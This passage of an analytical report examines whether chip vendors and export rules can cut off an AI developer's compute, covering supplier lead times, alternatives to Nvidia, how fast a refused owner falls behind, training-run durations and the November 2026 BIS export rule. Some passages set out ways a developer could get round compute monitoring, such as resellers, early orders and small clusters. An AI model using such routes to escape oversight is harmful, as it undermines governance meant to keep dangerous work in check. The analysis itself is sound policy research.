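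Customers can therefore swap places in Nvidia's queue. A developer that persuades another customer to swap could receive its chips months earlier without Nvidia making any more GPUs. Both companies in the 2024 swap answered to Musk, and Nvidia knew about the swap and accepted it. A developer that Nvidia had refused would find a swap harder, because it would need a partner willing to annoy Nvidia, or one willing to hide where the chips were going, which would be diversion.

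xAI's cluster kept growing, and the company became part of SpaceX in early 2026. It has since become a landlord too. In the spring SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to use its AI supercomputers. By October, according to Forlini, the deals between them were worth up to $120.5 billion. So a developer that left the cloud in 2024 now rents Nvidia GPUs to a competitor, which gives developers another place to rent but also another rival that can cut them off.

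### Who is missing from the table

The table is biased towards short waits because it includes only buyers that got a deal. A developer that Nvidia turned away, or that gave up after a year of vague answers, has little reason to announce it, particularly if it still hopes to buy from Nvidia later.

Suppose ten developers try to buy a first cluster. Six get their first racks after 12 months, and four give up after 24 months with none. The average wait is 12 months among the six who succeeded, but 16.8 months across all ten.

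The start dates add to the bias because companies announce a deal after agreeing the terms, by which time they may have been sharing forecasts with the seller for months. Five of the six purchases also involved a famous developer that could offer the chipmaker money and publicity, and the sixth was backed by a state. A year is therefore a reasonable guess for a well-funded developer that the seller wants as a customer, but the table gives no estimate for one that the seller doesn't want.

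### Who sells and who only rents

If Nvidia refused a developer, the obvious alternative would be AMD, which also sells its accelerators outright. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro were due to begin shipping AMD's Helios racks in the last quarter of 2026. AMD also works hard to win developers from Nvidia. It gave OpenAI the option on its shares and agreed to invest in Anthropic, so it would probably welcome a developer that had a grievance against Nvidia and several billion dollars to spend.

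AMD has less output than Nvidia. It expects customers to install roughly 3 gigawatts of its equipment in 2027. The example order of 50,000 GPUs, at about 140 megawatts, would take nearly 5% of that, compared with less than 1% of what Nvidia hopes to sell in its next fiscal year. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told analysts in November that the company knows "which data centers and which locations" its GPUs will go to. If Anthropic took its full 2 gigawatts in 2027 and OpenAI took one, they would use all 3, though Anthropic's order may well stretch over a longer period.

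Google used to offer TPUs only for rent. In 2025, as SemiAnalysis reported, it began selling TPU systems to several outside customers, and Anthropic alone wanted at least a million TPUs. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced plans to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them.

An order of 50,000 TPUs looks small next to Google's output. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. At that rate, it ships 50,000 in about six days. Those 50,000 would match 125,000 H100s, somewhat more than the first version of Colossus.

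Broadcom presumably can't sell TPUs to anyone without Google's consent, and Anthropic (2026) announced its April expansion as an agreement with both companies. That consent may be difficult to get, because Google competes with every developer that might ask. So far it has supplied Anthropic anyway, and OpenAI expects to be able to buy too. Still, Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", and a smaller developer would have less to offer Google in return for chips.

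Amazon mainly rents out its Trainium chips through its cloud division. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud over ten years, covering Trainium chips and up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. A developer that turned to Amazon after Nvidia refused it would get computing, possibly quite soon, but would again be renting from a cloud company. Meta and Microsoft also have their own accelerators, though Epoch AI notes that they make far fewer than Google and Amazon do.

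A developer can also commission its own chip. OpenAI has done so with Broadcom, and Anthropic revealed a plan for a custom chip in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). The developer then owns the design, so no other chip designer can refuse to sell it. But it still needs a company such as Broadcom to turn the design into something TSMC can make. Tom's Hardware notes that Broadcom does this work for both Google's TPU and OpenAI's chip. Broadcom also does it for Meta, so a developer that fell out with Broadcom would lose several alternatives to Nvidia at once.

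### How long a second choice would take

The table gives rough estimates of the wait for a new order placed in December 2026. They are based on the histories above and assume that the supplier wants the business.

| Supplier | Can the developer own the chips? | Wait for the first large deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | 6 to 12 months |
| Google | Yes, if Google agrees to sell | 12 to 18 months |
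| Amazon | Probably not | No purchase to wait for |
| Custom chip | Yes | More than two years |

The AMD range comes mostly from Anthropic's order, with a little time added because a newcomer can't expect the same treatment. For TPUs, 12 months is about what Anthropic waited, and 18 months is the upper end of its planning period. Broadcom's other customers have waited about as long. One placed a $1 billion order in the autumn of 2025 for delivery in late 2026. Meta had ordered its first gigawatt of custom chips by the time of Broadcom's mid-2026 earnings call, and deliveries start in the second half of 2027, according to AllMind AI's *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call*.

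The $1 billion order is encouraging for smaller buyers because the example cluster would cost far more, at least $3.5 billion. But Broadcom's largest customers have claimed much of its future output. Tan's forecasts for 2027 and 2028 total about 21 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI, if OpenAI's later chips arrive in 2028. That is some 70% of the 30 gigawatts Broadcom foresees.

Tan also told analysts that Broadcom could "ship significantly more" but was holding its forecast down, partly because customers might not have their buildings ready. On the same call, he said that demand exceeded the forecast and that Broadcom was trying to secure more supply. Both could be true if some customers lack chips and others lack ready buildings. A developer with power and cooling already connected might then get an earlier delivery date than its size would suggest.

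A custom chip takes longest because someone has to design it first. OpenAI and Broadcom had been working together for about 18 months when they announced their partnership in October 2025. Broadcom shipped the first chips, named Jalapeño, in the quarter to August 2026, a little over two years after the work began. Large deployments, of 1.3 gigawatts, follow in 2027. On the same schedule, a developer that started in December 2026 would get its first chips in early 2029.

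Even that may be optimistic. Google commissioned a different version of its newest TPU from the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, and Tan told analysts that Broadcom's version was shipping first although MediaTek had started earlier. Tan was talking about a competitor, but his account suggests that a company with Google's experience can still get a chip later than it might have hoped. Jalapeño is also best at inference, which means running a finished model. Tan said that it beats Nvidia's Grace Blackwell at inference but gave no comparison for training. A developer that wants its first cluster mainly for training might therefore wait two years for a chip that is poorly suited to the job.

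Software adds time as well. Most AI code was written for Nvidia's GPUs, so a developer has to adapt it for other chips and find out what runs slowly. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, said at an AMD event in July that Claude had set up AMD's servers by itself over a weekend. That suggests AI is quickly lowering this barrier, though Brown was speaking a day after AMD agreed to invest in Anthropic, and setting up servers is only the first step. Anthropic told investors that the system it uses to spread work across Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips took "years of significant investment".

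If Nvidia accepts a developer's order and then never delivers, the developer might wait 40 weeks before realising that it needs another supplier. If it then went to AMD, its first racks would arrive 15 to 21 months after the original order, including that wait. It could avoid most of this delay by ordering from both companies at the start, but it would need two deposits, software that runs on both chips and some confidence that Nvidia wouldn't mind.

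### The same factories

Buyers who switch to any of these suppliers would still depend on TSMC and face the HBM shortage. According to AMD's specifications, an MI455X has 432 gigabytes of HBM, 50% more than a B300 or Rubin GPU, so an order of 50,000 MI455Xs would need 21.6 million gigabytes. Broadcom doesn't supply memory to its customers, and Tan warned that the shortage can delay their use of Broadcom's chips.

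These alternatives are real, even though they depend on the same factories as Nvidia. If Nvidia refused to supply a developer, the developer could still buy from AMD, because TSMC would keep making AMD's chips and SK Hynix would keep selling memory to AMD. The shared factories do limit how fast AMD can grow.

The refusal also wouldn't reduce the total number of accelerators in the world. Nvidia would sell the 50,000 GPUs to someone else, perhaps a cloud company that had also planned to buy from AMD. If that company then bought fewer MI455Xs, AMD could sell some of them to the developer. In a shortage this might take a long time and free far fewer than 50,000 chips, but it would help the developer.

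The shared factories would matter much more if the refusal came from TSMC or a government instead of Nvidia. If TSMC stopped making chips for a particular developer, that developer would lose its custom chip, whoever had designed it. TSMC would find it harder to block a developer that bought standard GPUs, because it sells to AMD and doesn't control where AMD's racks end up. While Nvidia could only withhold its own chips, a government could block all these routes by ordering every chipmaker under its jurisdiction not to supply the developer.

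### Huawei

Huawei is the main source of accelerators outside this system. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes most of its Ascend chips. Huawei is hardly an option for developers in the United States and allied countries. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Ascend chips could breach American export rules. Huawei matters mostly to Chinese developers, who may have no other way to buy accelerators in bulk.

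Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Independent analysts thought it could make several times as many. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output.

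Even if Huawei made all 600,000 of the 910Cs it plans for 2026, their total computing power would be small by the standards of its American rivals. A 910C has about 80% of the computing power of an H100, so together they would equal about 480,000 H100s. By You's estimate, Broadcom shipped four times that much computing power in TPUs in a single quarter. A developer that wanted the equivalent of 50,000 of those TPUs would need around 156,000 910Cs, about a quarter of Huawei's planned production for the year. It would compete for them with every other Chinese company that couldn't get enough Nvidia GPUs. The plan doesn't include Huawei's newer Ascend 950 series, so the total for 2026 could be higher.

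Huawei has also depended on TSMC more than its position suggests. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies, which reached Huawei through other companies. Huawei also relied on HBM stockpiled from foreign makers before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. It has since announced its own memory for the Ascend 950. If that memory works and Huawei can make enough of it, its supply will be independent of TSMC and the three big HBM makers for the first time.

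Developers can train large models on Huawei's Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Tang et al., Huawei, 2025) describes training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of them. The chips did useful work at 30% of their theoretical maximum speed, a respectable figure for a model of that design. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, lost access to American chips after Washington put it on a trade blacklist. A year later, in January 2026, it released a much smaller image model that it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware.

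DeepSeek had a worse experience. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers in its offices. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. Huawei's own researchers know the chips best and can ask the designers for help, so their experience is probably a poor guide to how an outside developer would do. DeepSeek's engineers were among the world's best at getting the most out of limited hardware, so a weaker team should have expected at least as much trouble with the chips of that time.

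## What a refusal to supply would do to a developer that owns its chips

A developer that Nvidia refused could probably get its first large AMD deliveries within six to 12 months. If it already had a working cluster, though, it might not need them. The argument that a chipmaker can use allocation as a cutoff has five premises:

1. A developer can't keep doing frontier work without new accelerators.
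2. The chipmaker can tell which orders are for that developer.
3. The chipmaker can refuse those orders, and will.
4. No other source can fill the gap in time.
5. A developer that falls behind in computing has to stop its dangerous work.

If all five premises are true, a chipmaker could cut off a developer that had left the cloud. But if each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three.

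Resellers can hide who a buyer is, and a chipmaker needs a legal right and a motive to refuse an order. Even if Nvidia knew exactly which orders to refuse and refused them all, a developer might still be able to do dangerous work with the chips it already has.

People disagree about which work is dangerous. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wants to avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, without human oversight. Another example of dangerous work is training a model that can break into other people's computers. These two need different amounts of computing, and a refusal to supply chips affects them differently.

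### Running machines and future machines

A refusal to supply stops a developer that owns its chips from adding more, but it can keep using the ones it has. A developer that owns 30,000 GPUs and wants 20,000 more would still have 30,000 on the day of the refusal and almost as many a year later. If it rented them instead, a cloud cutoff would leave it with none that same day. The provider would close the account, the training run would halt, and the developer might also lose access to the saved copies of its models.

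Nvidia could also withdraw technical support and software updates. That would be a nuisance, but the software already installed would keep working. Nvidia has denied that its GPUs contain a kill switch, so it presumably can't turn off a cluster it has sold.

The effect of a refusal depends heavily on when it comes. If Nvidia refuses before the developer has placed an order, it can withhold the whole cluster, because the developer has no chips of its own yet. The developer can keep working on rented chips, but it has to stay in the cloud for longer, where a provider can cut it off. If that happened too, the developer would have nothing to train on until another supplier delivered.

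Midway through delivery, the developer has about half the cluster it wanted and can use that half as long as it can connect the racks. Nvidia also sells much of the networking equipment, so a developer that feared a refusal would be wise to have the switches and cables delivered first. Nvidia's leverage at this stage comes mostly from what it has yet to deliver. To get the other 25,000 GPUs, the developer might accept conditions that it would reject once the last rack had arrived.

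Once Nvidia has delivered the whole cluster, it can withhold only replacements, spare parts and the next cluster. The developer can keep using the chips it has, but its competitors keep buying new ones.

### How fast the owner falls behind

If an owner loses a share f of its chips each year and can't replace them, it has (1 − f)ᵗ of its original computing after t years. If the leading developers' computing grows by a factor of g each year, theirs is gᵗ times as large as it was. Dividing one by the other gives the owner's computing relative to the leaders':

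relative computing after t years = ((1 − f) ÷ g)ᵗ.

A result of 100% means the owner has kept its original position relative to the leaders, and 50% means it has fallen to half that position.

The annual loss, f, is probably around 4%. An unsigned research page, *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, uses that figure for permanent failures. It cites a study of 608 H100s in which eight developed one kind of permanent memory fault within 146 days, a rate of 3.3% a year. Goedecke, a blogger, repeats an online comment about a university cluster that lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or under 4% a year. This evidence is weak, especially for newer liquid-cooled racks, but the exact value of f has little effect on the result after one year. With g at 4, raising f from 4% to 10% lowers that result only from 24% to 22.5%.

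The growth factor, g, matters much more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 1.7 million. The world's computing capacity grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The table uses both growth rates, with f at 4%, and adds a case in which the leaders stop expanding.

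| Growth of the leaders' computing | g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as OpenAI's in 2024 and 2025 | 4 | 24% | 6% | 1.4% |
| As fast as the world's | 2.6 | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| None | 1 | 96% | 92% | 88% |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) also reports that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year. That would be too high a value for g, because part of the increase comes from training for longer, which an owner that is refused new chips can also do.

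Fourfold growth may not last three years either. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. Within a few years they may no longer be able to increase their share, and their growth would then slow to roughly that of the world's supply, unless chip production sped up.

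If the leading developers stopped buying chips, for instance under an agreement to slow AI development, a developer that vendors refused to supply would hardly fall behind them. A refusal would therefore affect a developer's relative position least during a general pause, when governments might most want vendors to refuse.

The formula leaves out how much computing power the owner started with. At 2.5 H100s each, 50,000 B300s have the computing power of about 125,000 H100s. That is 7% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and less than 2% of what it would have at the end of 2026 if it quadrupled again. At that growth rate, a year of refusal would take the owner from just under 2% of OpenAI's computing power to about 0.4%. The owner was never close to matching OpenAI, so this punishment is less severe than it looks. Refusing to supply the owner would be necessary only if 2% of OpenAI's computing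 power were enough for dangerous work.

### A large training run in 23 days

The strongest objection to allocation as a cutoff is that 2% is plenty. The GPU in a GB300 rack can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Developers get less than that in practice because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Meta reported using 38% to 43% of the theoretical maximum when it trained the largest Llama 3 model, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. The time needed for 10²⁶ operations is then

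10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2 million seconds, or 23 days.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumptions. The B300s in eight-GPU servers are about 10% slower, and a less experienced team might manage only 30% utilisation. Together these would stretch the run to 34 days. Training at 8-bit precision could roughly halve the time.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that these included models that set new performance records. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some had used considerably less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The totals include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*,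 2026). In under a month, the example cluster could therefore perform as many operations as it took to train most of these models.

The word "most" may leave out the models that matter here. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the statement could be true even if Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models used more. Nesov considers a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the first Fable model, which would take the example cluster 69 days. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 116 days on the same cluster. For the next, larger Claude model, Nesov guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷, which would take almost a year. The cluster is too small to keep up with runs of that size, but it could repeat the smaller ones.

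A refusal midway through delivery may also come too late. The table assumes that 20 racks arrive each week and that the developer starts training only after deliveries stop.

| Nvidia stops deliveries after | GPUs delivered | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 5,760 | 201 days | 2.8 years |
| 9 weeks | 12,960 | 89 days | 447 days |
| 17 weeks | 24,480 | 47 days | 236 days |
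| 26 weeks | 37,440 | 31 days | 155 days |
| 35 weeks (full delivery) | 50,000 | 23 days | 116 days |

To keep the developer from performing 10²⁶ operations within three months, Nvidia would have to stop deliveries after about nine weeks, with three-quarters of the order still to come. Stopping at week 26 would leave the developer without a quarter of its GPUs and delay it by eight days.

Better algorithms reduce the effect of a refusal further each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can reach the same capability with a sixth of the computing. After one year at that rate, an owner that was refused supply and had lost 4% of its GPUs could match the 23-day run in four days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier, lower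 estimate of threefold, which would shorten the run to eight days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

These gains don't help the owner catch up with competitors that have them too, but they let it reach a fixed level of capability later. In 90 days, the cluster can perform about 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations. If a competitor trained a model with 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, the owner could match that model in a 90-day run about nine months later with sixfold gains a year, or 15 months later with threefold gains. If a danger begins at a particular level of capability, a refusal after delivery would delay the owner in reaching that level by roughly as long.

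Models can also improve without a larger first stage of training. Radar Digital reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference came from Anthropic's later work on the models. Such work also uses computing power, but an owner with a fixed cluster can keep doing it.

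### Experiments and users need chips too

The 23-day calculation covers only one successful training run. Developers first have to run experiments to find out what to train. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to final training runs. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of all its computing to serve users. A developer that divided its computing the same way would have less than a quarter of its cluster left for final runs, so the 23-day run would take more than three months.

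A refused owner might also miss some of the sixfold annual gain. Its competitors don't publish everything they discover, and testing its own ideas takes computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

With equally good researchers and a quarter of the leaders' research computing, a developer would progress at 0.25^0.45, or 54%, of their speed. If the leaders gained sixfold in a year, the developer would gain about 2.6-fold. Tadepalli concludes that the importance of experiments favours regulation that restricts research computing, and a refusal to supply chips is a crude way to restrict it. But assuming equally good researchers may be too generous, because AI systems now do much of the research and they also run on chips.

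Some improvements appear only in very large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. An owner with a fixed cluster could miss techniques that pay off only in runs larger than its cluster can handle. This would become a serious handicap if the leaders moved to runs of 10²⁷ operations or more, but the example cluster is not small by 2026 standards.

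A refusal would probably do the most harm to a developer's ability to serve users. Demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year in mid-2026, while the world's capacity to supply it grew three- to fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A developer that can't buy chips has to turn customers away, raise prices or offer a smaller model, which leaves it less revenue for salaries and research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). That is enough to buy the whole example cluster at Blackwell prices about once a month.

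A refusal could badly damage a company that wants a billion users, but a developer that wants one dangerous model doesn't need any users and can give the whole cluster to research and training. The example cluster has more computing power than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2023, which leaves plenty of room for experiments.

The owner can also stop developing its own models and download someone else's. In October 2026, the best model with publicly available weights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the hacking ability that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. As long as companies keep releasing such models, an owner that is refused chips can stay within about seven months of the leaders in this ability. Z.ai is another name for Zhipu, which is on the American blacklist but evidently can still compete.

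The claim that a developer must stop its dangerous work when it falls behind is therefore the weakest of the five premises. It is most plausible for recursive self-improvement, where the developer needs chips both for experiments and for the AI systems that run them. Even there, falling behind could slow the work without stopping it. The main uncertainty is how much computing the work needs. How bad Anthropic's disclosure is for agreements that rely on monitoring computing also depends on that amount, as Nesov told backslashN.

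### Lead time as a warning

A refusal to supply works best before the chips are delivered, so the lead time could give useful warning. Once a developer orders a cluster, governments and the chipmaker have some time to find out what it is for and decide whether to stop the delivery.

At the lead times quoted in late 2026, the first GB300 rack would arrive between week 14 and week 26. If 20 racks a week followed and the developer could use each one immediately, it would complete 10²⁶ operations about 15 weeks later, between week 29 and week 41. Installation would add to that time. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave took about three months to start earning money from delivered machines in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. An order would therefore give roughly seven months to a year of warning before the developer reached 10²⁶ operations.

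Not everyone gets that much warning. The server maker knows about the order on the first day, and Nvidia probably does too for one this large, but both have just made a sale and have little reason to warn anyone. Outsiders may notice the building first. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, which would give them more warning than the chip lead time does. A 140-megawatt site can be built much faster, as xAI's 122 days in Memphis suggest, and if a developer leases a finished building, outsiders have almost nothing to notice.

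The warning also assumes that someone has a reason to refuse while the chips are still on order:

time left to refuse = date of the last delivery − date when the reason appears.

Suppose a developer orders 50,000 GPUs in December 2026 to run an ordinary chatbot business. At 20 racks a week, it has all of them by early 2028. That spring it drops its safety rules and starts training a model to attack computer networks. The order came more than a year before the danger, but nobody had grounds to object during that time. The developer may have been honest when it placed the order and later changed its plans or its management.

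Long lead times make this more likely. A developer that expects to wait 40 weeks has to order earlier than one that expects to wait 14, and Dell and Nvidia both encourage customers to plan well ahead. The chipmaker then receives the order when it knows less about how the developer will use the cluster. A shortage gives the chipmaker longer to change its mind, but a developer that fears a refusal can also use the shortage as a good commercial excuse for ordering early.

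Ordering early is expensive for a developer that wants to keep up with the leaders. If the leaders' computing quadruples each year for two years, the developer would need about 17 times its present computing to match them and allow for failures. An owner of 50,000 B300s would have to buy more than 800,000 GPUs for nearly $60 billion. Many would be outdated before the developer needed them, because the computing a dollar buys grows by 49% a year on Epoch AI's figures. But a developer that wants only enough computing for one dangerous model can order it all at the start.

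The size of that order is also falling. In late 2026, performing 10²⁶ operations in three months takes about 13,000 GPUs, or 180 racks. With a sixfold gain in efficiency, a developer could reach the same capability a year later with about 2,100 GPUs in 30 racks, for roughly $150 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring has to cover more hardware over time or cover a great deal from the start. A server maker could fill an order for 30 racks from its own allocation, and Nvidia might never learn who the buyer was.

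## Cases in which chip shipments were stopped

A chipmaker can cut off a developer only if it can tell which orders are for that developer and stop them from arriving. Chipmakers have so far been better at stopping shipments than at finding out who will use the chips. In November 2026, a new American export rule barred Nvidia from shipping to many of its Asian customers without a licence, and deliveries to four countries stopped within days. But Nvidia had earlier sold more than $800 million worth of chips to a company on its own block list, and TSMC had made processor dies that ended up in Huawei's accelerators.

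### The November 2026 export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, announced the rule on November 15. It filed the text the next day and put it into force on November 19. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was meant to keep customers from getting around export restrictions by remotely using data centres in third countries.

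Under earlier American export controls, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best GPUs could still rent them in Malaysia. BIS had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing isn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes two main changes. Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. They also need a licence to ship the chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo.

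The table applies these requirements to some imaginary buyers.

| Buyer and site | Does the seller need an export licence? |
|---|---|
| American developer building in the United States | No, because the sale is not an export |
| American developer building in Singapore | No, if it qualifies for the exemption, but the seller has to report the sale |
| Singaporean developer building in Singapore | Yes |
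| Norwegian cloud company renting a large cluster to a Chinese company | Yes |
| Chinese company's subsidiary building in Norway | Yes |

The requirement in the last row is older than the others. BIS introduced it in November 2023 and confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

BIS defines a large amount of computing as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The GPU in a GB300 rack can perform about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores at least 40,000, and 300 of them, or just over four racks, reach the threshold. Those 300 GPUs would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that the 50,000-GPU example cluster could perform in 23 days, so the threshold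 is far below the size of a frontier training cluster.

BIS treats chips that are already running more leniently. Data centres that were providing this much computing to Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening to withhold their next chips, which is also the main threat a chipmaker can make against an owner. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that BIS's May guidance also did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using or servicing their chips, at least until further notice.

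On paper, BIS has more control over delivered chips than Nvidia does. The new rule also covers some changes of use after export. A data centre abroad that switches from European to Chinese customers may need a licence, even if it bought its machines second-hand. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so operators may well challenge them.

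### How the deliveries stopped

Nvidia was already in trouble over chips reaching China. On November 8, its independent directors opened an investigation into Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Huang resigned a few days before BIS published the rule.

Nvidia gave up some sales that the US government had approved. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against licensing certain chips for China with a case-by-case review. One condition capped a product's shipments to China and Macau at half the amount the seller shipped to customers for use in the United States. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper GPUs to China in the October quarter. It had stopped by November 18, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments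 despite US approval* (Betz, 2026), and it left Chinese data centre revenue out of its next forecast.

Giving up these sales is the closest of the 2026 cases to a voluntary refusal, because Nvidia had permission to continue. It also cost Nvidia little, since the sales made up about 2% of its data centre revenue. Nvidia had good reason to be cautious while investigators were looking into its Chinese business, and Beijing was pressing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. It seems unlikely that Nvidia was worried about what any particular customer would do with the chips.

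At least two server makers paused shipments to Southeast Asia before Nvidia told them to, according to TechPowerUp, citing Nikkei Asia. Nvidia gave that instruction later in November, shortly after its board reinstated Huang on November 23.

On November 26, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia wouldn't let their orders ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The newspaper's three sources did not make clear whether the halt was temporary.

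The halt was quick compared with the pace of a large delivery. The Financial Times report came 11 days after the rule was announced. At 20 racks a week, a buyer in Singapore would have received about 31 more racks in that time, less than 5% of the 695 in the example order.

This is good evidence that Nvidia can stop a delivery even when Dell or Supermicro holds the contract with the buyer. It is weaker evidence that server makers would obey if Nvidia objected to a customer only for its own reasons. Dell and Supermicro had to comply with the export rule themselves, and at least two server makers acted before they heard from Nvidia. Without such a rule, server makers would obey mainly for fear of losing their own GPU supply. That is a strong reason during a shortage, but these events didn't test it.

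### Four countries or the whole world?

Accounts differ on how far Nvidia's halt extended. The Financial Times described a stop in four of the five countries the rule covers, leaving out Brazil. Nikkei Asia, citing documents and emails, reported that Nvidia had told its partners to halt all server shipments immediately. Even orders Nvidia had approved before the rule had to go through its Global Trade Compliance review again, which usually takes eight weeks or longer. Buyers in the affected region could not yet reapply.

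At the October quarter's rate, a complete stop lasting eight weeks would hold up about $66 billion of Nvidia's data centre sales. On December 6, Nvidia's partner Asus said that its server deliveries were continuing under the applicable rules, and Compal, another partner, called reports of disruption to its server business untrue, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Reviews Shipments Involving Taiwan as Server Makers Report Operations*. Both companies have an interest in reassuring investors, but neither could easily hide a large stock of servers it wasn't allowed to ship.

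The accounts are consistent if Nvidia ordered a general pause, let shipments resume as it rechecked them, and continued to block those to Southeast Asia. The Financial Times would then have heard from the buyers most affected by the pause. Alternatively, "all" in the emails may have meant all orders that need export approval. In either case, an American developer building in the United States might face a delay, but Nvidia would have no reason under the rule to refuse the order.

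The length of that delay would depend on when the review took place. If Nvidia began an eight-week review only when a rack was ready to ship, the 14 to 26 weeks that manufacturers quoted for a GB300 rack would become 22 to 34. If it reviewed the order while the factory was still building the rack, the buyer might lose no time. Orders that were nearly finished in late November would be delayed most, and some might not ship until late January 2027.

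A stop at this stage also costs the server maker money. If it had borrowed at 8% a year to build all 695 Blackwell racks in the example order, worth about $3.5 billion, holding them for eight weeks would cost it about $43 million in interest. Nikkei Asia's sources described severe financial pressure in Nvidia's supply chain, as one would expect if server makers had paid for GPUs they couldn't deliver.

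Nvidia disclosed in a December 4 filing that it was re-examining certain past shipments in Taiwan for compliance with American rules. Customers headquartered there accounted for $30.3 billion of its October-quarter revenue, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan*, from the investor newsletter Second Order by TKN (2026). Many of these customers are probably server makers, so Nvidia can't infer much about where its chips end up from the country on its invoices.

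The newsletter reports that Taiwan's economics ministry is also considering wider export controls on advanced chips. These controls could matter more than another review by Nvidia, because TSMC also makes AMD's and Google's accelerators.

### Committees and location checks

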